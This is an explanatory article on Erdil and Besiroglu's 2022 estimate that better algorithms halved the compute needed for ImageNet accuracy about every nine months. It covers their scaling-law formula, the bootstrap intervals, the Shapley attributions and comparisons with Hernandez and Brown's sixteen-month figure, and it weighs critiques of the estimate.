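# Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision

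## What the paper set out to measure, and the method it replaced

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is a statistical study of why image-recognition software improved so much between roughly 2012 and 2022. Researchers used far more computation, gathered larger collections of training images and invented better methods. Because these changes happened at the same time, Erdil and Besiroglu tried to separate how much each contributed to the improvement. In their best-known result, they estimated that better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Each halving has the same effect as doubling the available computation. They also found that better algorithms had mattered about as much as increased computation.

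Both authors worked at Epoch (now Epoch AI), a research organisation that studies trends in AI, and Besiroglu also belonged to the research group MIT FutureTech. The first version of the paper appeared on 10 December 2022 and the fourth in August 2023. In the paper, "algorithm" covers the design of the network, the training procedure and any other change that helps without adding computation or data.

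### The basic terms

ImageNet is a database of more than 14 million photographs labeled by hand. Most research uses a subset with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Given a new photograph, a model ranks the categories from most to least likely. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the first guess is correct, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct label is among the first five. AlexNet, a neural network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built at the University of Toronto, won the annual ImageNet contest in 2012 by more than ten percentage points. Studies of progress usually start with AlexNet, which had a top-1 accuracy of about 63%. By 2020 the best models exceeded 88%.

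Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. AlexNet took a few hundred quadrillion. A neural scaling law is an empirical relationship between performance and compute, data or model size. As these inputs grow, error tends to fall along a smooth and fairly predictable curve. Researchers can use these curves to express a gain in accuracy as an equivalent amount of extra compute.

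Suppose a design from 2015 needs 8 units of compute to reach 70% accuracy, and a design from 2016 needs only 4. The newer design is twice as efficient at that accuracy, though it need not be any more accurate. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some base year. A laboratory with 8 units in 2016 therefore has an effective compute of 16, measured in 2015 units, because it can do what would have taken 16 units a year earlier. If it also triples its hardware to 24 units, its effective compute is 48. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that effective compute doubles every nine months when hardware stays the same.

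### Holding accuracy fixed

The earlier estimate came from two researchers at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, took their idea from classical computer science, where one compares sorting algorithms by the work each needs to sort a list of the same length. A neural network has no equally clear measure of how hard its task is, so they held accuracy constant and counted the compute needed to reach it. They proceeded as follows:

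1. They trained a copy of AlexNet for 90 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and set the target at its accuracy, 79.1% top-5.
2. They took open-source re-implementations of later networks and trained them on ImageNet, mostly with the suggested settings and little tuning.
3. For each network they recorded how many epochs it needed to match AlexNet.
4. They multiplied the number of epochs by the number of images per epoch and by the operations per image.
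5. They picked out the networks that had set a new low when they appeared, and measured how fast the low was falling.

AlexNet trained for 90 epochs at 0.77 billion operations per image, or about 69 billion operations for each image in the training set. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 4 epochs at 0.39 billion, or about 1.6 billion. The number of images was the same for both, so AlexNet took about 44 times as much computation in total. The full series of record holders appears below, with dates and totals from OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list for tracking such records. One teraflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a trillion operations per second.

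| Network | Date | Epochs to match AlexNet | Billion operations per image | Total compute (teraflop/s-days) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25 |
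| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44 |

A 44-fold fall over seven years is about five and a half halvings, or one roughly every 16 months, which is the doubling time that Hernandez and Brown report. Moore's law, the historical trend in the cost of hardware, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. The networks saved computation in different ways. GoogLeNet needed far fewer passes over the data but did more than twice as much arithmetic on each image, while the ShuffleNets needed more passes than GoogLeNet but did very little arithmetic in each one.

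The exact multiple depends on some fairly arbitrary choices, as Hernandez and Brown acknowledge. AlexNet came within a fraction of a point of its final accuracy after 62 epochs, and if its creators had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold, though the doubling time would have lengthened by only under two months. A smoother schedule for the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the network, often raised the measured efficiency of the later models by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown also did not train EfficientNet, the last point in the series, and relied on figures from its developers.

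OpenAI compared the result to inflation. A unit of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012, so comparisons across years need an adjustment, as they do for dollars. Hernandez and Brown applied this adjustment to the largest AI experiments. The compute used in those experiments had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency at AlexNet's accuracy had grown 25-fold, so they multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of the paper speculative. They had measured the efficiency gain on small networks at 2012's level of accuracy, and applying it to the biggest systems of 2018 is safe only if a better algorithm saves about the same proportion of compute at every level of performance.

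### The objection to a fixed threshold

Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that the efficiency gain between the same two designs is constant across accuracy targets. In the invented example, the older design needs 2 units of compute to reach 60% accuracy and the newer one needs 1.5, a 1.3-fold gain. At 70% they need 8 and 4 units, a 2-fold gain. If the older design then begins to level off, it might need 100 units to reach 75% while the newer one needs 10, a 10-fold gain. If the older design can't reach 80% with any amount of compute, the gain at that target is infinite.

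The 16-month figure describes progress towards AlexNet's accuracy, and another target might have given quite a different rate. Better algorithms look unimportant when an old model can reach an easy target with some added compute, but they get nearly all the credit when the target is so hard that added compute may never be enough. Epoch AI, in its summary of the paper, says the rate could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the target.

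In Hernandez and Brown's own measurements, VGG-11, a network from 2014, needed about 38% more compute than AlexNet to match AlexNet's accuracy, so their method counts it as a step backwards. Yet in their training runs VGG-11 finished at 86.8% top-5 accuracy, against AlexNet's 79.0%. ResNet-50 finished at 92.8% but counts as only a 2.2-fold gain. A low accuracy target favours small networks that need little compute, which is probably why three of the five records after AlexNet went to MobileNet and the ShuffleNets, all designed for mobile devices.

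Hernandez and Brown had worried about this too, so they repeated the exercise with ResNet-50's accuracy as the target. They found a 10-fold gain and a doubling time of 17 months, close to the first result. That is some evidence against a strong dependence on the threshold, though the second estimate compares just two networks, and neither target covers the accuracies that only the newest models could reach. They also thought their approach understated overall progress, because AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and measuring from AlexNet leaves out that advance. They suggested that fitting scaling laws might solve the problem, because a fitted curve can be used to estimate the compute needed for training runs that are too expensive to carry out. Erdil and Besiroglu took a similar approach.

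Later experiments on language models support the objection, at least for some innovations. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs, an older design that processes text one step at a time, and small Transformers, the design that largely replaced them. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a Transformer at an easier target and 29 times as much at a harder one. But when the researchers removed several post-2017 refinements from a modern Transformer, the resulting gap stayed about the same size as compute grew. A fixed threshold can therefore work well enough for one improvement and mislead badly for another, and finding out which requires measurements at several scales. These experiments used small text models, however, and do not show how large the effect was in computer vision.

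The difficulty also affects the concept of effective compute. *GATE* (2025), which presents an economic model of AI automation, notes that progress may be more pronounced at some scales than at others, which a single multiplier cannot express. It adds that algorithms may reduce the resources needed for existing capabilities faster than they make new ones possible. *GATE* still uses the concept as a useful simplification.

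### Using models as their authors trained them

Another problem with re-running every method at one modest level of performance is that some methods work well only at the scale they were designed for. Erdil and Besiroglu credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with the distinction between improvements that help at any scale, as a fast sorting algorithm does, and those that are ways of adapting to bigger computers. In their analogy from the theory of algorithms, one procedure takes 1,000 × N steps on a problem of size N, and another takes N × N. The second is faster for every problem smaller than 1,000, so a programmer with a small computer would be right to choose it. Above that size the first is faster, by a margin that grows with the problem.

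Computer vision has a clear case of this in the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) found that when they trained it on ImageNet alone, without strong measures against overfitting, it scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. ResNets are convolutional networks, an older family with built-in assumptions about images, such as that neighbouring pixels belong together. The Vision Transformer has to learn most of this from examples, and ImageNet's 1.3 million images were too few. When trained on about 300 million images, it outperformed the ResNets. One version reached 87.8% on ImageNet, against 87.5% for a very large ResNet trained on the same images, and used about one-fifteenth of the computing time. Dosovitskiy and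 colleagues point out that some of that saving may come from differences in the training procedure. Erdil and Besiroglu also mention an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature Vision Transformer performed poorly when given only as much compute as a convolutional network from 1989.

A small-scale test would thus have shown no improvement from one of the decade's more important inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that each method should be judged at a scale that brings out its strengths, and that the paper that introduced it is a natural place to find such a scale. They therefore trained no models themselves. They collected the accuracy, training compute, number of training images and year of roughly a hundred published systems, and fitted a single statistical model, similar in form to a scaling law, to all of them. If later systems do better than earlier ones with the same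 compute and data, they attribute the difference to algorithms and use the fitted curve to convert it into an equivalent amount of compute. The data cover the whole range of accuracies that researchers reached, so nobody has to choose one target accuracy in advance.

The nine-month figure is an observational estimate. Hernandez and Brown could hold the data and most of the training procedure constant while they changed the network. In the published record, compute and data mostly grew as methods improved, and only the statistical model separates their effects. The model also assumes a steady yearly gain that is the same for small and large computing budgets. The advantage of a method like the Vision Transformer grows with scale, so the estimate reflects its average advantage over the sizes at which its developers happened to train it.

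## How to estimate the rate from published models

An estimate from the published record starts with a list of models. Erdil and Besiroglu used a list of 124, all tested on ImageNet. It extends a collection that Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues compiled for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) to find out how heavily progress in AI depends on computing power. They went through 1,058 papers on image recognition, translation and other tasks, and many of the papers gave no details of their computation.

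Erdil and Besiroglu included at most three of the best models from any one paper. Papers in this field often present several sizes of a network built on the same new idea, and counting each size as separate evidence would make the estimate look more certain than it is. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues give this reason for the same limit in their later study of text models, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024).

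They also left out re-implementations, which are later programmers' versions of older networks, because they found the reported accuracies unreliable. A 2012 design rerun in 2020 may also benefit from 2020's software libraries, and some of the decade's progress would then count in favour of the old design.

Erdil and Besiroglu also left out networks found by neural architecture search, in which a program trains and compares many candidate designs. They expected these networks to respond differently to added compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute behind well-known results, includes a search that trained 12,800 networks and used roughly 4,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

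### Working out the compute

Most papers do not report how much compute a model took, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it from other details. If a paper describes the network and its training schedule, one can count the operations:

training compute = operations per forward pass × 3 × epochs × number of images

A forward pass calculates the network's answer for one image. During training, a backward pass then calculates how each connection should change to reduce the error. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so the factor of 3 covers both.

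If a paper gives only the hardware and the training time, there is a second formula:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the manufacturer's peak speed that the chips sustain in practice. It stays well below 1, partly because chips have to wait for data from memory or other chips. Erdil and Besiroglu often assumed 0.3 when they had no better information. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends 0.3 for large language models and 0.4 for other networks.

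OpenAI worked out AlexNet's compute both ways. A forward pass takes about 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition, which makes 1.5 billion operations. Multiplying by 3, by 90 epochs and by 1.2 million images gives a little under 500 quadrillion; OpenAI's own figure is 470 quadrillion, presumably from less rounded inputs. AlexNet's creators had trained it for five to six days on two graphics chips with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations per second each. At 33% utilisation, that comes to about 500 quadrillion. (Hernandez and Brown's total for AlexNet is lower, apparently because they counted a multiplication and its addition as one operation.)

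The two methods do not always agree so well. Epoch AI compared them on a few models and found differences of up to a factor of 1.7, and OpenAI aimed only for accuracy within a factor of two or three. Both organisations prefer to count operations when they can. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guidelines for its current database, allows an error of about a factor of three in either direction, even for estimates in its most confident category.

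Errors of this size are fairly minor because the compute used to train leading models grew by much more. AlexNet trained on two chips for under a week, while NoisyStudent, a 2019 model, trained on about 1,000 of Google's specialised AI chips for six days. The statistical model also uses the logarithm of compute, so with the coefficients given below, doubling AlexNet's compute would raise its predicted accuracy by less than two percentage points.

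### A curve with two bottlenecks

The simplest way to look for algorithmic progress in such a dataset is to fit a straight line to the logarithms of error and compute, then add the year as a second explanatory variable. Thompson and colleagues first fitted the line without the year and found that compute grows with roughly the ninth power of performance, so halving the error rate takes about 500 times as much compute. When they included the year, three years of better algorithms were worth a tenfold increase in compute, or a doubling about every 11 months. This is close to Erdil and Besiroglu's later estimate, but it was only a robustness check, and Thompson and colleagues measured compute as the operations in a single pass through the network.

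A line of this kind does not distinguish a method that saves compute from one that gets by with fewer images. To separate them, Erdil and Besiroglu used this formula:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

P is top-1 accuracy. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The symbol σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It rises quickly at first and then flattens: σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(4) is 0.98. The two inputs are

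C = α1 + αYear × (Year − 2012) + αcompute × log(compute)

D = β1 + βYear × (Year − 2012) + βdata × log(images)

where "log" is the natural logarithm. Compute is in multiples of AlexNet's 470 quadrillion operations, and images are in multiples of ImageNet's 1.28 million. The coefficient αcompute measures how far C rises when researchers use more compute. αYear measures how far it rises in a year when they use the same amount, and this is compute-augmenting progress, meaning better algorithms that act like extra compute. βdata and βYear do the same for training images, so βYear stands for data-augmenting progress.

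AlexNet is a convenient test because it dates from 2012 and the logarithm of 1 is zero, which leaves only α1 and β1. Their fitted values are 0.889 and 1.783, so the predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or about 0.61. AlexNet's actual accuracy was about 0.63.

Because the formula multiplies two numbers below 1, the result can't exceed either one. With 2012's algorithms and only ImageNet to train on, unlimited compute would push σ(C) to 1 but raise accuracy only to 85.6%. With AlexNet's compute, unlimited images would raise it to at most 70.9%. When a model is short of either compute or data, adding more of the other therefore helps very little.

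Scaling laws have the same property, and the formula turns into one at high accuracies. When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^(−x), so the product is close to 1 − e^(−C) − e^(−D). C contains the logarithm of compute, which makes e^(−C) a power of compute, and the error becomes

1 − P ≈ A / compute^αcompute + B / images^βdata

Hoffmann and colleagues had published a law of this form for language models in 2022, but with the number of parameters in place of compute. Erdil and Besiroglu used compute because it fitted their data better. They also let A and B shrink over time, at rates that depend on αYear and βYear. The approximation is poor for AlexNet, where it gives an error of 58% and the full formula gives 39%, but it improves as both C and D grow.

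Real models scatter around any such curve, so the full version includes random noise. Erdil and Besiroglu added the noise to the log-odds of accuracy, log(P/(1 − P)), so a typical miss in accuracy gets smaller as accuracy approaches 100%. They list the fitted noise as −2.160, which is evidently the logarithm of a standard deviation of about 0.115. This amounts to nearly three percentage points for a model at 60% accuracy and just over one for a model at 88%.

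### Fitting the curve

The fit can separate the effect of compute from that of newer methods only because compute budgets did not grow in step with algorithmic improvements. Comparing models from the same year with different budgets helps estimate the value of compute, and the value of newer methods can be estimated from models with similar budgets but different years.

Even so, 124 models are not many for a formula with seven unknowns, and the effect of data is especially hard to estimate. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore started from a prior for each unknown, which is an assumption about its likely values made before seeing the data. Each prior was a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for α1, β1 and the logarithm of the noise, and 0.09 for the four coefficients on year, compute and images. The priors act as a penalty that grows with the square of a coefficient, so a coefficient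 ends up large only if that improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty. To choose the variances, they repeatedly fitted the formula to all models but one, predicted the missing one and kept the settings that predicted best. Without priors, about 5% of their resampled datasets produced unrealistic values for the effect of data.

Erdil and Besiroglu measured uncertainty with a bootstrap because textbook standard errors work when one set of coefficients fits clearly best, and here quite different sets sometimes fitted almost equally well. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original, so that some models appeared more than once and others not at all, and fitted the formula to each. The spread of the estimates indicates how much the result depends on which models happened to be in the original dataset.

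| Coefficient | Meaning | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α1 | AlexNet's starting value for C | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
| αYear | Rise in C per year from better algorithms | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| αcompute | Rise in C per unit of log compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β1 | AlexNet's starting value for D | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| βYear | Rise in D per year from better algorithms | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
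| βdata | Rise in D per unit of log images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

Erdil and Besiroglu label these intervals 95% in the heading of their table and 90% in its caption. Either way, the interval for αYear lies above zero, which is evidence that later methods used compute better. The interval for βYear includes zero, so the data do not show whether later methods also used images better.

Using a single αYear for the whole decade assumes a steady pace. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate a separate value for each year, but they had too few models, most of them from the later years. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, had enough data to relax this assumption. They ran a similar regression, also with scores in log-odds, on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They divided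 the models into three periods and estimated efficiency separately for each period and each major developer. Progress shared across the field multiplied compute efficiency by 7.5 between the first and last periods, which is a doubling roughly every seven months when measured between the periods' midpoints.

### From coefficients to a doubling time

Suppose a laboratory wants to keep C where it is while using half as much compute. Halving compute lowers C by αcompute × log 2. Better algorithms raise C by αYear every year. The time they need to make up the loss is

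doubling time = log 2 × αcompute / αYear

With the estimates in the table, this is 0.693 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years, or 8.1 months. Erdil and Besiroglu instead report the average over the bootstrap samples, which is 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40 months. The average is higher than 8.1 months because αYear is in the denominator, so a few samples with a very small αYear produce very long doubling times and pull the average up.

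Forecasters usually want a yearly rate. A doubling time of 8.95 months gives 12/8.95, or 1.34, doublings a year, and 2 to the power of 1.34 is about 2.5. Algorithms alone therefore increased effective compute about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude (OOM), over roughly 2012 to 2022. The ends of the interval for the doubling time correspond to about 1.4-fold and 10-fold a year. Epoch AI also uses 0.4 OOM per year for this estimate in its forecasting model, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775.

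Erdil and Besiroglu write that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by an equivalent of 100.96% each year. This figure is the ratio αYear/αcompute, a growth rate in natural logarithms, so the yearly multiple is e^1.0096, or about 2.7. The percentage is easy to misread as a yearly doubling, which would mean a doubling time of 12 months and contradict their own result. The multiple differs from the 2.5 implied by their doubling time because averaging growth rates over the samples gives a slightly different result from averaging doubling times. The corresponding figure for data is 37.64%, with an interval from well below zero to 134.46%, and it converts to a 1.46-fold gain per year.

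The nine-month figure includes only compute-augmenting progress. When Ho and colleagues adapted the method to language models, they included data-augmenting progress as well. A language model's training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the network times the amount of text, so savings on the two multiply. If better algorithms halved both the necessary network size and the necessary text every 16 months, they would halve the necessary compute every 8 months. Ho and colleagues' actual estimate for 2012 to 2023 is also about eight months, with a 95% interval of around 5 to 14 months.

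### Dividing the improvement among its causes

A doubling time measures how fast algorithms improve, but how much of the improvement between two particular models came from algorithms also depends on how much more compute and data the later model had. On the curve, an extra unit of C adds less accuracy when C is already high, so whichever cause one adds first is credited with more of the improvement.

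Take AlexNet and an invented model from 2016 with ten times the compute and the same images. The formula gives accuracies of 60.7% and 75.1%, a gain of 14.4 points. One can make the change in either order:

| Order | Gain from algorithms | Gain from compute |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms first, then compute | 10.4 points | 4.0 points |
| Compute first, then algorithms | 8.6 points | 5.8 points |
| Average | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |

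The averages in the last row are the Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members. Algorithms account for 9.5 of the 14.4 points, or 66%, and compute accounts for the other 34%. If data changes as well, there are six possible orders instead of two, but the procedure is the same.

These shares depend heavily on how much compute grew. Under the fitted coefficients, four years of better algorithms were equivalent to using about 62 times as much compute, while compute in the example grew only tenfold. If the 2016 model had used a hundred times AlexNet's compute, algorithms and compute would have had almost equal shares.

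Erdil and Besiroglu did the same calculation for eleven pairs of well-known models, and these seven cover the range of their results. ResNeXt-101 is a refinement of the ResNet design, BiT-L is a very large ResNet trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and ViT-e is a very large Vision Transformer.

| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | no change |
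| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | no change |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
| ResNet50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Algorithms account for about 25% to 70% of the gains. Their share is highest in the early comparisons, where the training images stayed the same, and much lower once developers began to train on huge image collections with far more compute. The formula assumes a constant yearly gain from algorithms, so the decline in their share comes from faster growth in the other inputs and is not evidence that invention slowed down. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points changes the shares only slightly.

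*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2022) short summary of their paper, attributes roughly 45% of overall progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to data. The comparisons of AlexNet with BiT-L and ViT-e, which span most of the decade, give similar splits. Considering only progress after ResNet would give a smaller share for algorithms and a larger one for data.

Mertens and colleagues also use Shapley values, but they apply them to the differences in score across all their models, many of which came out at about the same time. Shared algorithmic progress explains only 3% to 10% of those differences, depending on the sample. This doesn't conflict with the figures for vision, because shared progress can't explain differences between models of the same age. Their comparison of the best models from the first and last periods is closer to the vision analysis. The later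 model used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared algorithms, and they found that added compute alone could account for the entire improvement.

Erdil and Besiroglu also split the contribution of algorithms into compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress. Between AlexNet and ResNet50, compute-augmenting progress accounts for 59.7% of the total improvement and data-augmenting progress for 5.2%. Between ResNeXt-101 and ViT-e, the figures are 24.2% and 6.1%. Across all eleven pairs, compute-augmenting progress explains roughly four to eleven times as much as data-augmenting progress, so most of the measured algorithmic progress acted like extra compute. This comparison is uncertain because the data-augmenting part depends on βYear, whose interval includes zero.

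## How to check whether the estimate can be trusted

The interval of 4 to 25 months covers only the error that comes from which models happened to be in the dataset. It doesn't cover a wrong formula, a poor benchmark or a pattern in how laboratories choose their computing budgets. Each of these problems would leave its own signs, and some would bias the estimated rate in a known direction.

### Thin data

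With only 124 models, Erdil and Besiroglu did not always find one clear best fit. When they tried several versions of the formula, 2% to 5% of the resampled datasets produced a best fit far from the usual one, and the estimates were unevenly spread. This problem does not consistently bias the estimate in one direction, but it adds more uncertainty toward slower progress. The top of the interval is about 16 months above the average, while the bottom is about 5 months below it.

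The coefficients' intervals have conflicting 90% and 95% labels, so the interval for the doubling time may also be mislabeled. If it actually covers 90%, the 95% interval would be wider. Its upper end of 25 months is imprecise in either case, because with only 100 resampled datasets, each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three of them.

More than half of the models were trained on the same ImageNet images, so the estimated effect of extra data depends on the rest. Developers usually trained those models on a larger collection first and then on ImageNet. An image from another collection may be less useful than one from ImageNet, but the formula gives them equal weight. Correcting for this did not improve the fit.

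Erdil and Besiroglu also assumed a steady pace because they had little data, and they warn against treating their result as evidence that the pace was constant. One check is to let the rate change at some date, as Ho and colleagues did for language models, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. They found faster progress after each date, but the difference was large only for 2017, and they had too little data to rule out smaller changes. The vision dataset is smaller and most of its models are recent, so the nine-month estimate could be an average of a slow period and a fast one.

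### The formula and the benchmark

Under the fitted formula, three years of better algorithms improve performance as much as multiplying compute by about 22, whether a laboratory has one chip or a thousand. The formula therefore implies that compute and algorithms can replace each other in any proportion. To test this, one could train three models: one with 2020's algorithms and 100 units of compute, one with 2021's and 10 units, and one with 2022's and 1 unit. The formula predicts that the middle model will score between the other two. If it beat both, a balance of compute and algorithms would work better than a lot of one and little of the other, contrary to the formula.

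The published record contains few such unusual combinations. Around the usual balance, both assumptions predict nearly the same accuracies, so the fit can't show which is correct. The estimate is therefore more reliable as a description of models that people built than as a prediction for a 2012 design with a 2022 compute budget. The record may also make compute look more necessary than it is, because techniques made for large models often do worse than older ones at small sizes, and developers have little reason to perfect methods for small budgets. If so, αcompute is too high and the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low.

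The formula also lets accuracy approach 100% when compute and data are unlimited. Perhaps 1% or 2% of ImageNet's test images have wrong labels, and others could reasonably belong to several categories, so the real ceiling is probably lower. This error is likely to be small for models at around 90% accuracy, but it would matter more if someone extended the curve towards 100%.

A more serious concern is that researchers could adjust their ideas in response to ImageNet scores, and some of the resulting gains may not carry over to other images. Models trained to withstand deliberately altered pictures score lower on ImageNet than ordinary models, yet they can do better after further training on more varied classification tasks. The formula counts tuning to the benchmark as algorithmic progress, so it probably overstates progress in recognising images generally. A better test would compare old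 and new models on tasks that neither set of developers had optimised for. Newer benchmarks are closer to practical uses, but they lack the scores for older models that a study of a whole decade needs.

### Nine months or sixteen

Hernandez and Brown estimated a doubling time of 16 months for roughly the same period. Their figure lies inside Erdil and Besiroglu's interval, so chance alone could explain the difference. Erdil and Besiroglu nevertheless suggest two causes: a low accuracy target and improvements in software libraries, the ready-made code that runs a network's calculations on a chip.

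Erdil and Besiroglu support the first with a table of how long better algorithms take to halve the compute needed for a given accuracy. They do not explain how they calculated these times. The last column below comes from putting their published coefficients and ImageNet's number of images into the formula and comparing the compute needed in 2012 and 2022.

| Top-1 accuracy | Published halving time | Halving time from the formula |
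|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 7.4 months |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 5.2 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months | no finite answer |

The close match suggests that the published figures are predictions of the fitted curve and not separate measurements. They also undermine the explanation. At 60%, a little below AlexNet's accuracy, the halving time is 7.7 months, only one month longer than at 80%. A low target would therefore account for very little of the gap between 9 and 16 months. Hernandez and Brown's own check, with ResNet-50's higher accuracy as the target, gave 17 months, which is slightly slower when this explanation predicts a faster rate. (Erdil and Besiroglu give AlexNet's top-1 accuracy as 36.7% in this discussion, which is evidently its error rate.)

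The 88% row needs particular caution because, with ImageNet's images alone, the accuracy given by the formula can't exceed 85.6% with 2012's algorithms or about 87.8% with 2022's, however much compute is used. The claim that the choice of target can change the rate tenfold depends on this row, since the other four rows differ by a factor of only 1.4.

The second explanation doesn't work well either. A better library lets a chip finish the same operations sooner, but Hernandez and Brown counted the operations, so faster libraries did not affect their result. They list better use of chips and less precise arithmetic among the gains they left out. Such gains can save a lot of money. In DawnBench, a public competition, the cost of training a network to ResNet-50's accuracy fell 184-fold in less than a year, from $2,323 to $12.60, though cheaper cloud computing and better hardware also contributed.

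Erdil and Besiroglu mostly counted operations too. Libraries could affect their estimate only where they inferred compute from training time. If they assumed that a chip ran at 30% of its peak speed and it really ran at 45%, the model used 1.5 times as many operations as they thought, and they would attribute the difference to a better algorithm. That 1.5-fold error is small compared with the roughly ten-thousandfold gain that a nine-month doubling time implies over a decade.

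Other features of Hernandez and Brown's experiment may explain more. Their copy of AlexNet set the network's starting values with a better method than the original did. The later networks were designed for high final accuracy, and nobody had tuned them to pass AlexNet's level quickly. Both features make the measured gain too small.

### When budgets depend on algorithms

A regression on published models is reliable only if computing budgets are unrelated to differences in algorithmic quality among models from the same year. But a laboratory can test its methods in small experiments before deciding how much to spend on a large one, so its budget may depend on the quality of its algorithms. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this can distort the estimated rate of progress in either direction.

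The estimated doubling time can be wrong if laboratories that use more compute also have better or worse algorithms than others in the same year. In the vision estimate, ten times as much compute raises C, the formula's measure of effective compute, by 0.355, and a year of better algorithms raises it by 0.159. If one laboratory uses ten times as much compute as another in the same year and its algorithms are also a year ahead, its C is higher by 0.514. With only the year and the amount of compute as inputs, a regression attributes the whole difference to compute. This raises αcompute from 0.154 to 0.223, which lengthens the doubling time from 8.1 to 11.7 months even if αYear stays the same. If the laboratory with more compute has algorithms that are a year behind, the regression attributes too little to compute and the doubling time falls to 4.4 months.

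The regression understates the rate of progress if better algorithms tend to be used with larger budgets, and overstates it if they tend to be used with smaller ones. Both patterns are plausible, because the best-funded groups may also employ the best researchers, but a group with a better method may see no need to spend as much. The Vision Transformer, for example, combined a new design with a very large training set, while the designers of MobileNet and the ShuffleNets looked for methods that needed little compute.

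Whitfill simulated the effect for data efficiency, using the years and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' language study. He ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation between algorithmic quality and dataset size. The true rate of progress was 45% a year, but the regression estimate was 16.5% when the correlation was 0.5 and 93% when it was −0.5. If these are treated as continuous growth rates, a true doubling time of 18 months would be estimated as 50 months or 9 months, respectively. Whitfill warns against taking the exact sizes of these errors seriously, because they depend on how much algorithmic quality is assumed to vary among laboratories.

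The argument also applies to vision because both studies assign the same algorithmic quality to every laboratory in a given year. Whitfill applies it to almost all estimates drawn from observational data. For language models, there is also a hint that the estimated rate of progress is too high. Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37 for the effect of data, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. The estimated rate has this exponent in its denominator, so a rough first correction would make progress about nine times slower. However, the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset.

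A similar check in vision would be to train one fixed design with many amounts of compute and compare the slope with the fitted αcompute of 0.154. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month estimate largely avoids this problem because they ran most of the networks themselves instead of relying on the amounts of compute that laboratories had chosen.

### Gains that grow with compute

The fitted formula gives small and large laboratories the same percentage gain from a year of progress. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on text, however, the Transformer's compute advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from 7.9-fold to 29-fold (6.3-fold to 26-fold in an earlier version of the paper). In their fitted curves, the part of the error that training can remove is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.067 for the LSTM and −0.093 for the Transformer, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute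 nearly doubles the Transformer's advantage.

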